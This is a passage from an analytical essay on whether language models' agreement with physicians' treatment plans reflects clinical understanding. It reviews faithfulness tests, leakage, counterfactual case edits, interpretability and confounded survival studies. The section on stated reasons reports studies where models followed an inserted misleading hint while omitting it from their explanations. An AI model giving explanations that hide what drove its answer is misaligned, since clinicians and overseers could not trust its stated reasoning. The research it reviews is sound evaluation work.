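The clinician's list of reasons needs the same scrutiny as the model's. Doctors usually write their notes after deciding what to do, and partly for other people. Wu and colleagues note that physicians have to explain their reasoning to obtain informed consent, meet the standard of care, support billing and work with colleagues. After *Montgomery*, a British doctor has a good reason to record that the 78-year-old heard about the risks of stroke and bleeding, whether or not either risk determined the treatment. The doctor has much less reason to record that the clinic was running late, or that another patient on the same drug bled to death last month, even if these affected the decision.

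People who write case reports are even further from the decision. They know how the case turned out, and they often choose it because the disease is rare or the diagnosis was difficult. They can leave out false starts and arrange the evidence so that it leads to the answer. They also rarely explain why clinicians ordered particular tests, so Qiu and colleagues could not calculate recall for models' choice of tests.

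A doctor who tries to explain a decision honestly may still get the explanation wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They tended to prefer the pair on the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies in the prescription of lipid lowering agents*, Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) asked general practitioners whether they would prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to a series of invented patients, and estimated from the answers which facts influenced each doctor. The doctors' descriptions of how they decided did not always fit the pattern of their decisions.

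Medical educators face this problem whenever they assess written reasoning. Jiang and colleagues discuss Revised-IDEA, a tool for scoring how well doctors explain their reasoning in hospital admission notes. Raters can use it quite consistently, but it measures only the quality of the written explanation. Like similar tools, it is based on the assumption that the explanation is a meaningful account of the doctor's thinking.

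Written reasons are still useful for judging whether a plan is justified. If the 78-year-old's notes cite a recent bleed and his informed refusal, a colleague can check both and conclude that withholding the drug was defensible, even if the doctor acted out of habit. If a model's output contains the same two reasons, it provides the same justification, but this doesn't show that the model reached the decision the way the doctor did.

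### Whether a model's stated reasons drive its answer

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the reasons a model states are the ones that produced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model may justify a medical recommendation convincingly without mentioning a misleading pattern it relied on. For example, a model might copy the usual ending of notes like the 78-year-old's and then cite the bleed because it makes a better argument. Reading the explanation would not reveal this, so researchers change the model's input and see whether its answer changes.

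*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions. Each model had to quote the words in the question that each step of its reasoning relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

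Some of the stated reasons in that 90% may still have been relevant. Suppose either the bleed or the patient's wishes would be enough for a model to withhold the anticoagulant. Removing one leaves the other, so the plan stays the same even though the model took both into account. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing facts one at a time gives only a lower limit on their influence.

They also point out that when facts were removed, the share of the models' wrong answers that became right was larger than the share of right answers that became wrong. They consider this a likely sign of unfaithful explanations. But ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to begin with, and all three models became slightly less accurate overall when facts were missing, so the models were making some use of the facts they cited.

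Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six mostly smaller or older models, using 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. Removing a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The answer changed less often when it was originally right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%).

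Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards. A less worrying explanation is that an easy question may contain several clues that point to the same answer, so removing one makes no difference. Models also changed their answers more often after a removal on questions they already answered inconsistently, so some of the changes may have been due to chance. In the researchers' worked example, one of the concepts they counted as decisive was a syndrome that the model had inferred. The syndrome does not appear in their summary of the case, so it is unclear what they removed.

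The study also compared pairs of models. They gave the same answer 81% of the time, but on average only 8.8% of the concepts that either model cited appeared on both lists. When the researchers asked the same model the same question ten times, its lists overlapped by only 3% to 14%, depending on the model. Much of the difference between models may therefore come from wording, or from picking a few concepts out of many relevant ones, rather than from different reasons for the answer.

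Adding a clue gives clearer results than removing one. Afolabi and colleagues inserted a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Although the hint changed their answers, it almost never appeared in the explanations from ChatGPT-5 and Gemini. It appeared in about half of Claude's. A pattern in the position of the correct answers had little effect on the models. In an earlier test, MedOmni-45° (2025), Ji and colleagues tried seven kinds of hint and found no model that performed well, resisted misleading hints and also disclosed their influence.

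Leaked clues in patients' records could have the same effect as a blunt hint in an exam question, even though records contain nothing like such a hint and a model might reasonably treat it as an instruction. A model could take its plan from the 78-year-old's appointment at the anticoagulant clinic and then explain it by his age, blood pressure and stroke score. Both the plan and the considerations would match the doctor's, although the model had weighed none of those considerations. To rule this out, researchers have to remove such clues and change the clinical facts.

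## Telling imitation from understanding

A model may match a physician's plan, and even give the physician's reasons, because it has learned what physicians usually write about such patients. Premise 5 is that the model did not merely copy its reasoning in this way.

*Imitation* here means producing the plan physicians usually write without basing it on the facts that justify it. Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but a testable definition is enough here. A model *understands* a treatment decision if its plan changes when, and only when, clinically relevant facts change enough to warrant a different plan. Not every relevant fact meets that condition, since a good doctor may take a new fact seriously and still keep the same plan.

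Imitation and understanding often lead to the same plan for a patient as the notes describe him. They come apart when someone edits the notes. Suppose a model has withheld the anticoagulant from the 78-year-old:

| Change to his notes | Plan if the model understands | Plan if the model imitates |
|---|---|---|
| He never had the stomach bleed, and he fears a stroke more than a bleed | Starts the drug | Still withholds it, as doctors often do for frail people who fall |
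| He is a retired judge instead of a retired bus driver | Still withholds it | May change, if doctors tend to treat the two differently |
| A new drug prevents strokes without causing bleeding | Starts the new drug | Withholds it, because no past notes mention the new drug |

Suppose one trainee has memorised a consultant's habits, such as "frail and falling, no anticoagulant", and another has learned why she makes each choice. Her habits suit 95 of 100 patients, and she notices the other five and treats them differently. The first trainee would agree with her on 95 patients and the second on all 100. Both scores are high, but the first trainee would score zero on a test made up entirely of patients like the other five.

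In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme imitator, an imaginary machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and replies by looking up the next line. No conversation within that length would distinguish it from an intelligent speaker, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. A medical version would store a good plan for every possible patient. It would pass every test in the table above, so it would count as understanding under the testable definition.

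Nobody could build a machine that stores an answer for every possible patient, because a hundred yes-or-no facts are enough to describe about 10^30 different patients. If a model plans well for many new combinations of facts, it must be applying something more general than stored answers. But Block is still right that behaviour alone can't fully settle how a system produces its answers.

### Clues that physicians leave in the record

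The simplest way for a model to match physicians' treatment plans without understanding them is through leakage, where the patient record it is given reveals the decision. Researchers can remove everything written after the decision, such as a discharge letter that lists an anticoagulant, but earlier entries can also reveal it. Doctors usually check kidney function before prescribing an anticoagulant because it affects the dose, so a kidney test ordered on the morning of the decision is a clue that the doctor is about to prescribe one.

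*Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with whether the patient survived three years, regardless of the result. The timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where the two could be compared. Doctors order tests when something worries them, so the order reflects some of their judgement.

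In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021), Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only administrative data, such as the patient's age and the first day's charges, with no test results or vital signs. The models still predicted deaths in hospital with an AUC of 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), close to published models that used full medical records. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warned that models with similar scores may be "looking over" clinicians' shoulders, using what clinicians do as a sign of what they suspect.

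Neither study tested a language model's treatment plans, but the second suggests a useful check. Researchers could give a model only the list of what clinicians had ordered, without results or descriptions of the patient, and count how often its plan matched the recorded one. If it matched 70% of recorded plans from the orders alone and 75% from the full notes, the 75% would be weak evidence that it had taken the patient's condition into account.

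Using such a clue is sometimes reasonable. A model that helps a doctor who has already ordered tests can take those orders into account, but it can't then provide an independent check on that doctor's judgement.

### Learning physicians' habits, including the bad ones

Language models learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, including medical articles, case reports and sometimes clinical notes. If physicians often write a certain plan after a certain kind of patient description, the model tends to produce that plan after similar descriptions. Some developers also train models directly on physicians' decisions, as IBM did with Watson for Oncology. If a hospital trains a model on its own recorded plans and then tests it on other patients from the same hospital, high agreement mostly shows that the model learned to reproduce the plans its physicians write.

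The form of good clinical writing may be easier to learn than the judgement behind it. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) scored three models against criteria written by experts. All three met all five criteria for style, but the best met only 52 of the 123 for reasoning, so a professional-sounding plan proves little about the reasoning behind it. This doesn't show that the models were imitating, because there were very few style criteria and people also find good style easier than good reasoning.

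Models can also pick up physicians' biases, and sharing those biases raises their agreement scores. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, consider it plausible that models inherit human-like biases from human-written text. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested for such biases by changing facts that should make no difference. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details but different labels for characteristics such as race, income, housing or sexual orientation. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as having a high income. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated.

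Some of these labels can legitimately affect a plan. A homeless patient, for example, may need different follow-up. But a high income is not a medical reason for a scan. The results don't show whether the models learned these tendencies from physicians or from other text.

### Answering from surface cues

A model may also respond to features of a test that have little to do with the patient. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft, used multiple-choice questions that combine text with a medical image. GPT-5 answered 86.6% of the questions from the journal JAMA correctly with the images and 82.9% without them. A high score on those questions is therefore very weak evidence that a model can read an image.

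The Microsoft team then selected questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that nobody should be able to answer without the image. Random guessing would score 20%. Without the images, GPT-5 scored 37.7%, which fell to 32.0% when the researchers shuffled the answer options. When they replaced all four wrong options with other plausible ones, the score fell to exactly 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's and OpenAI o3's scores fell in the same way, to 17% and 20%.

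The models had apparently been using the text to rule out some of the original options. That can be good exam technique, since a patient's age alone may exclude a disease, but a physician treating a patient has no list of four wrong plans to eliminate. GPT-5 also did use the images when it had them, scoring 90.9% with the images and the four new wrong options.

More recent evidence suggests that simple cues explain little of newer models' exam performance. García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The exams took place after the models' release, so the models can hardly have memorised the answers. The best score was 94.8%. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6%, and a program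 that used several surface features did no better.

That makes crude test-taking tricks an unlikely explanation, but subtler ones remain possible. Exam questions tend to describe typical patients, so a model could get most of them right by associating a familiar description with its usual answer. To test for this, researchers need cases in which a familiar description has a different correct answer.

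### Changing the facts of a case

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of cases for this purpose. Each pair starts with a patient from DDXPlus, a large set of artificial cases. To create the second case, a language model replaced the findings that distinguish the patient's disease from its closest rival and left everything else unchanged, so that the rival became the right diagnosis. A model that goes by the general picture rather than the distinguishing findings will give the original diagnosis for both cases.

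GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly. For those cases, it gave the same diagnosis for the edited version 51.9% of the time, correctly switched to the rival diagnosis about 29% of the time, and chose a third disease in the remaining 19%. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its diagnosis in 60.9% of the pairs where it had diagnosed the original case correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 43.0%. In over a third of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning took no account of the decisive findings.

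These results are poor, though the study's design makes them hard to interpret precisely. Chen and colleagues kept only patients for whom the true diagnosis and its rival were almost equally likely, within half a percentage point, so a correct answer to the original case may be partly luck. But when two diagnoses are that close, swapping the decisive findings should easily change which one is more likely. Four physicians checked a sample of 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% of them sound. The researchers compared only AI systems, however, so it is unclear how often doctors would have made the same mistake.

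Chen and colleagues used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 to check the edited cases, and kept a pair only if at least two of the models accepted the new diagnosis as correct. Each edited case they kept therefore had the approval of GPT-5, Gemini or both. Models may be able to recognise that the changed findings support a suggested diagnosis, but still fail to produce that diagnosis without the suggestion.

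The Microsoft researchers ran a similar test with images, replacing the original image with one that supported a different answer and leaving the question unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. It followed the new image in about half of the cases, so it was using the images but not reading them reliably.

A change to a case can affect a model without changing its answer. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model's confidence in its diagnosis shifted when findings were edited, even if the diagnosis stayed the same. The same approach would help with treatment plans. If deleting the 78-year-old's bleed raised a model's probability of starting the anticoagulant from 10% to 45%, its plan wouldn't change, but the bleed would clearly have influenced the model.

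A model that understands a case should also keep its plan steady when nothing relevant changes. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested four models on cases rewritten in emotional or contradictory language. Emotional wording reduced GPT-5's score by 39%, a larger drop than for DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3-Max. In 5 of 40 cases with contradictory wording, GPT-5 alone abandoned a judgement it had previously got right. But all four models remained good at recognising which patients were urgent.

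*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) used an AI system to attack other models by rewriting cases with distracting stories, misleading suggestions or physiologically impossible details. Each change targeted something the model had previously got right. All the models were easily misled, on open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones. Impossible details are relevant to a case, however, so not every change tested whether a model could ignore irrelevant information. The results are also better evidence that a weakness exists than of how often it would harm a patient, because a system searching for failures will find more of them than a hospital would see in ordinary use.

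Difficulty combining facts may also be a sign of imitation. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) sorted 301 questions about hospital records by how many reasoning steps they required. GPT-5.4's answers matched the clinicians' reference answers for 37.8% of one-step questions and 23.5% of those needing four or more steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 30.6% to 17.6%, and letting it think before answering did not significantly reduce the decline.

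This is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will get all four steps right only 66% of the time, however well they understand the patient. Summarizing every specialist's advice also gives a model more chances to differ from the reference answer. Basu cut each record to 8,000 characters. He checked that this didn't put the harder questions at a disadvantage, but both models did so badly on one-step questions, such as listing a patient's allergies, that something other than reasoning probably lowered their scores.

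### When habit gives the wrong answer

Researchers can also remove the answer that a model has learned to expect. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from the licensing-exam set MedQA and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. The patient and the medicine were the same, so Bedi and colleagues argued that a model that was really reasoning should do just as well.

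All six models did worse. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, work through a problem before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers to 57, and o3-mini from 65 to 54. The other four lost much more, between 26 and 38 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 fell from 55 right answers to 29.

The format may explain part of the decline. An examinee who chooses "none" has to reject every other option with confidence, which is harder than recognising a good one. Experienced exam-takers also know that "none" is seldom the right answer. Physicians might well lose marks too, but Bedi and colleagues did not test any. The large differences among the models are more informative, because all six were tested in the same format.

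The two reasoning models in the earlier study lost the least, but *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) casts some doubt on whether more reasoning solves the problem. It tested OpenAI's gpt-oss models on a large collection of medical tests at different levels of reasoning effort. More effort improved the results on nearly all of them, but not on a set where "none of the above" is the correct answer. The two reasoning models may have held up better for other reasons, such as different training.

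In real patients, a more common danger is that a familiar sign triggers a familiar response. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which people keep using a method they have learned when it no longer works. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 questions written to provoke this effect. In one, a patient taking an anticoagulant is less alert than usual, which would normally call for a brain scan to look for bleeding. But this patient was born without a brain, so the right answer is to ask for more information.

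Another question involves a blood pressure reading that is unreliable because of where it was taken. OpenAI's o1 proposed repeating the measurement on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist. The questions require only basic medical knowledge, and 53 of them include the option to seek more information. Five physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and most of the others were below 50%.

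Shidara and colleagues, from the same research group, repeated the test with newer models in January 2026. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%. The differences between the physicians' scores and those of Claude, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast were small enough to be due to chance. In about a year, the best models had gone from clearly worse than these physicians on this test to at least as good. For 20 of the questions, most of the physicians gave a wrong answer. Claude consistently answered 11 of those 20 correctly and five incorrectly.

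This counts against the strongest claims about what language models can never do. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) concluded that models have the clinical knowledge they need but rely on shallow rules of thumb, and that making models larger would not be enough to fix this. Training models to reason step by step seems to have fixed much of it, at least for questions like these. However, Kim and colleagues had put their questions online, so some of the newer models may have seen them during training. Also, with only five physicians, the true physician average could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 75%.

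Even good scores on these questions can depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the answer options. Warner and colleagues found that Grok 4's score on the same test varied by 11 percentage points when they shuffled the options, compared with 2 points when they reran it in the same order. GPT-5.1's score varied by 5 and 3 points, respectively. The average score across all 61 models they tested, many of them small, was only 37%, so the improvement is limited to the strongest models.

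More recent models also seem worse at recognising missing information than at confirming what a record contains. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test based on patients' records, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.76 on questions whose answer was "yes" and 0.67 on those marked "lack", for missing evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.77 and 0.65. This matters for treatment because the best plan is sometimes to gather more information first.

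The newer results make pure imitation an unlikely explanation for the best models' answers. These models often override a familiar pattern when the facts contradict it, but not reliably. The shortfall is largest on MedEinst's edited pairs, though the models in that study are about a year old or older. Most of these tests also concern diagnosis or exam questions. An equally large set of treatment decisions, each with one decisive fact changed, would test premise 5 more directly.

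### Looking inside a model

Behavioural tests leave Block's question open, so some researchers examine what happens inside a model. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, found surprisingly few studies of how medical language models reach their answers, rather than how often they are right.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a short case in which a woman 30 weeks pregnant has pain under her right ribs, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. When asked for one other symptom to check, the model suggested disturbed vision. This is a good choice because the case suggests pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect eyesight.

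Neither the case nor the answer mentioned pre-eclampsia. To find out whether the model had used the diagnosis anyway, the researchers broke down its internal activity into *features*, patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept. Features for pregnancy, high blood pressure and the other findings fed into features for pre-eclampsia, which led to the model's answer, disturbed vision. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested a symptom that fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem, another reasonable explanation for the pain.

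The diagnosis was present inside the model, and removing it changed the answer. That change makes the finding much stronger evidence than a written explanation, which may not be faithful to the process behind the answer. A simple lookup table that linked the whole case directly to "disturbed vision" would not contain the diagnosis as an intermediate step.

This is only one textbook case, in a small model that is now two years old. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also relies on a simplified copy of the model, which can miss part of what the original does. A trainee who had only memorised the pattern could take the same steps, from symptoms to pre-eclampsia to a question about eyesight, without knowing why the disease affects vision.

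Similar methods can help locate bias. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), Ahsan and colleagues found that information about a patient's gender was concentrated in a small part of the models they studied. Altering it there changed some clinical predictions, such as a patient's risk of depression. Information about race was more spread out and harder to alter. Experiments like this can show that a model uses a fact such as gender, but a clinician still has to decide whether it should, because gender is relevant to only some risks.

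### Physicians also learn by imitation

Medical students copy their teachers, junior doctors follow local custom, and many experienced doctors would struggle to explain every rule they use, so it may seem unfair to criticize a model for imitating doctors.

Learning by imitation is fine as long as the trainee's decisions come to depend on the facts. The second trainee also began by watching the consultant. Medical schools make some effort to teach this dependence on the facts. Teachers, as You and colleagues point out, ask students how a diagnosis would change if a key symptom were absent or different, which is much like editing a case for a language model.

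Physicians don't always pass such tests either. The five who answered mARC-QA got a third of the questions wrong on average, and emergency physicians relied too heavily on chest pain when deciding whom to test for a heart attack. A fair study would give the same edited cases to physicians and models. If physicians kept the old diagnosis in half of MedEinst's edited pairs, we would interpret GPT-5's result very differently.

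The same exam score may not mean the same thing for a person and a model. García-Hidalgo compared how difficult each question was for human candidates and for models. The correlation was only 0.40, whereas it was 0.63 in a simulation in which the models were simply stronger candidates. Examiners know from experience that a doctor who can answer the hard questions can usually answer the easy ones, but this may not hold for a model that has difficulty with different questions.

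### Whether understanding matters if the plans are good

Patients care more about getting the right treatment than about how someone chose it. Doctors prescribe drugs even when nobody fully understands how they work. If a model's plans are consistently good, a hospital could reasonably ask why it matters whether the model understands them.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared AI systems with physicians on about 150 primary care cases. Initial treatment plans from Anthropic's Opus scored 86.6 out of 100, those from Doctorina, a clinical AI product, scored 83.7, and the physicians' plans scored 61.2. About 21% of the physicians' cases received a poor or very poor verdict, compared with about 5% for each AI system.

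For some uses, such as flagging plans that depart from local practice, imitation is enough. The simple flowchart matched the best language models on the Berlin heart patients without any understanding of medicine. A hospital could still use it safely for patients who fit its rules, as long as someone noticed the patients who didn't.

Good results on one group of patients may not carry over to another. The memorising trainee was right about 95% of the consultant's patients because only 5% were exceptions. In a clinic for frail older people, where perhaps 30% would be exceptions, the same habits would be right only 70% of the time. The second trainee would do equally well in both clinics. A new drug or a revised guideline could also make the memorising trainee less accurate, even in the original clinic.

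The imitator would also keep making mistakes on the same kinds of patient, such as the 78-year-old if he had never had a bleed. Before relying on a model, a hospital can check for these mistakes by testing it on edited versions of its own patients' notes, including plenty of exceptions. The more the hospital's future patients will differ from those in the original study, the more it needs this test.

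## Whether agreement predicts what happens to patients

Hospital databases often record both how physicians treated patients and how long those patients lived, so researchers can check whether patients did better when their treatment matched a model's recommendation. If they clearly did, agreement would look valuable, however the model arrived at its plans. But physicians chose the treatments partly by judging who was likely to do well, and that could also explain the better outcomes.

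### Liver cancer in South Korea

In *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 13,614 South Korean patients with the most common type of liver cancer. They gave ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 (all now old) a table of each patient's tumour details, blood tests, liver function and general fitness, along with the US and European guidelines in force when the patient fell ill. They asked each model to name the single best treatment. Two liver specialists then judged whether it was the same kind of treatment the patient had received.

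ChatGPT's recommendation matched the treatment listed in the registry in 31.1% of cases, Gemini's in 32.7% and Claude's in 26.8%. The registry listed the treatments patients received, not the ones physicians first advised, so some mismatches may have occurred only because a patient refused the advised treatment.

Yang and colleagues compared survival using a *hazard ratio*, which here is the death rate among matched patients divided by the death rate among mismatched patients. A ratio below 1 means matched patients died at a lower rate. Suppose mismatched patients die at a steady rate of 10 per 100 patients per year, which leaves about 61% alive after five years. With a hazard ratio of 0.743, about 69% of matched patients would be alive after five years.

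These are the hazard ratios for ChatGPT:

| Stage of cancer | No adjustment | Regression | Weighting | Weighting and regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.626 | 0.743 | 0.847 | 0.789 |
| Advanced | 2.271 | 1.650 | 1.513 | 1.571 |

Regression estimates how much each recorded characteristic affects survival and adjusts for it. Weighting counts some patients more than others so that the matched and mismatched groups are similar on those characteristics. In intermediate disease, the adjusted ratio was 1.008, practically no difference between the groups. The results for Gemini and Claude followed a similar pattern.

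The figures probably reflect physicians choosing treatments to suit their patients' health, and so don't show that physicians should follow ChatGPT's recommendations in early disease and depart from them in advanced disease. In early disease, ChatGPT often recommended surgery. In 1,682 of its 2,923 mismatches, it recommended surgery for patients who had received one of two gentler treatments: destroying the tumour with heat, or injecting chemotherapy into the artery that feeds it. The mismatched patients were about three years older than the matched ones, and their blood tests showed weaker livers. Surgeons had good reason not to operate on some of these patients, who were likely to die sooner whatever treatment they received.

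In advanced disease, by contrast, the mismatched patients were healthier. The guidelines favoured drug treatment, but physicians often treated the tumour directly in patients who seemed strong enough, and these patients counted as mismatches. The mismatched patients had healthier livers, and cancer had spread beyond the liver in 23.7% of them, compared with 62.4% of the matched patients. The matched group also included very ill patients for whom both ChatGPT and the physicians recommended only comfort care.

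Epidemiologists call this problem *confounding by indication*. Physicians have reasons for giving a treatment to some patients and not others, so the two groups differ before treatment in ways that affect how they fare.

### A treatment that makes no difference

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Of 1,000 patients with early liver cancer, 600 have good liver function and 400 have poor liver function. In the first group 70% survive five years, and in the second 40% do, whether they have surgery or the alternative. Surgeons operate on 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. A model recommends surgery for everyone.

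| | Had surgery (match) | Had the alternative (mismatch) |
|---|---|---|
| Good liver function | 480 patients, 70% survive | 120 patients, 70% survive |
| Poor liver function | 80 patients, 40% survive | 320 patients, 40% survive |
| Everyone | 560 patients, 66% survive | 440 patients, 48% survive |

Matched patients do almost 18 percentage points better, even though the choice of treatment makes no difference and the model recommends the same one for every patient. If the model recommended the alternative for everyone instead, matched patients would do worse by the same amount.

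Comparing patients with similar liver function makes the gap disappear, but only if researchers measure liver function accurately. If they use a blood test that puts 20% of patients in the wrong group, adjusting for the test result reduces the gap only to about 13 points.

In the Korean study, every method of adjustment moved the hazard ratios closer to 1. The registry did not include the tumour's position in the liver, which helps determine whether a surgeon can remove it, so nobody knows how much further adjusting for position would have moved the ratios. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the analysis with only the patients who had survived a year. This guards against a treatment looking good because patients had to live long enough to receive it, but it does not make the two groups equally healthy.

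In a more revealing check, the researchers compared patients who had received the same treatment. Those for whom ChatGPT had recommended it did not consistently live longer. For example, among patients with early disease whose tumours physicians had destroyed with heat, survival was no better when ChatGPT had recommended that treatment. Much of the apparent benefit of agreement may therefore come from differences in which patients received which treatment. Survival also did not differ detectably between patients whose care matched the recommendations of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, once the researchers had weighted the three groups to make them similar.

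Yang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of selection bias and describe their findings as associations. Yet The ASCO Post's *HCC* quotes them as concluding that language models "can help support treatment decisions for early-stage liver cancer". The survival figures are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may well be true.

The study is more informative about what drove the choices. Yang and colleagues fitted decision trees, which predict a choice through a series of yes-or-no questions, to the physicians' treatments and to each model's recommendations. Cancer stage was the most important factor for the physicians and for every model. After that, physicians' choices depended mainly on platelet count and blood clotting, both of which reflect liver function, whereas the models' choices depended more on the size and number of tumours and whether they had grown into a major vein. The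 physicians and the models therefore weighed the same facts differently, a finding that doesn't depend on the survival data.

### Survival times borrowed from other patients

In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how long patients would have lived if they had followed the advice of HCC-STAR, their language model trained on about 30,000 US liver cancer cases. For patients from 12 Chinese hospitals, they estimated a median survival of 51 months under the model's recommendations, compared with 29 and 32 months under two sets of guidelines.

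HCC-STAR's recommendations did not change any patient's treatment. When a patient had not received the recommended treatment, Cui and colleagues substituted the survival of a randomly chosen patient who had. If HCC-STAR recommended surgery for a man whose liver was too weak for it, they could have used the survival of a much healthier man in place of his.

In the invented example, this method gives a five-year survival of 66% for a program that always recommends surgery and 48% for one that always recommends the alternative, although the true figure is 58% for both. In their survival analyses, Cui and colleagues also left out patients who died around the time of an operation, which makes surgery look safer than it is.

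The paper acknowledges that confounding by indication affects the estimates and that only a prospective study could show a benefit. It also splits patients by predicted risk, which should make the comparisons somewhat fairer. The advantage remained among low-risk patients but was smaller among high-risk ones. However, HCC-STAR predicted the risk, and patients within a risk group can still differ in their fitness for surgery. The 51-month figure does not measure how long patients would live if their treatment followed the model's recommendations.

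Targeted Oncology's *Machine Learning Model May Optimize Treatment Selection and Survival in HCC* (2025) reports a 54% lower risk of death when treatment followed a program that chooses between liver transplant and surgery. Surgeons don't assign scarce livers at random, so patients whose treatment followed the program may have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival.

### Seventeen patients in intensive care

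*Enhancing Predictive Modeling for Respiratory Support with LLM-Driven Guideline Adherence* (Lu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,261 intensive care stays at a California hospital. The patients were struggling to breathe and received either warm, high-flow oxygen through the nose or pressurized air through a mask. A statistical model predicted which treatment would better keep each patient off a ventilator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked that prediction against guidelines and the patient's notes, and made the final recommendation.

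Among patients for whom Claude recommended nasal oxygen, 24.5% of those who received it later needed a ventilator, compared with 52.9% of those who received the mask. Lu and colleagues present this as a 97% increase in risk when physicians departed from the recommendation. But only 17 of the 205 patients received the mask, and nine of them later needed a ventilator. With so few patients, the true rate for the mask could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 75%.

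Physicians may also have chosen the mask for those 17 patients because they looked sicker. After Lu and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses and two severity scores, the association between following a nasal oxygen recommendation and avoiding a ventilator was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.057). The association with avoiding death or discharge to a hospice was barely significant (p = 0.046).

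Leakage is also possible, because Claude read up to three days of clinical notes from before the decision. That could help explain why 91.7% of the patients for whom Claude recommended nasal oxygen received it, compared with 70.3% for the statistical model alone.

Three intensive care physicians also reviewed 20 of the cases. Claude's recommendations followed the guidelines in 19, but the physicians agreed with only 13. They objected in part because Claude had missed reasons to avoid the mask, such as vomiting blood. This review is better evidence about Claude's judgement than the comparison of outcomes is.

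### The AI Clinician

Researchers had argued over this kind of evidence before language models became common. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician, a program for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains that the program sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and used past records to work out which of 25 treatments would most reduce deaths in each state.

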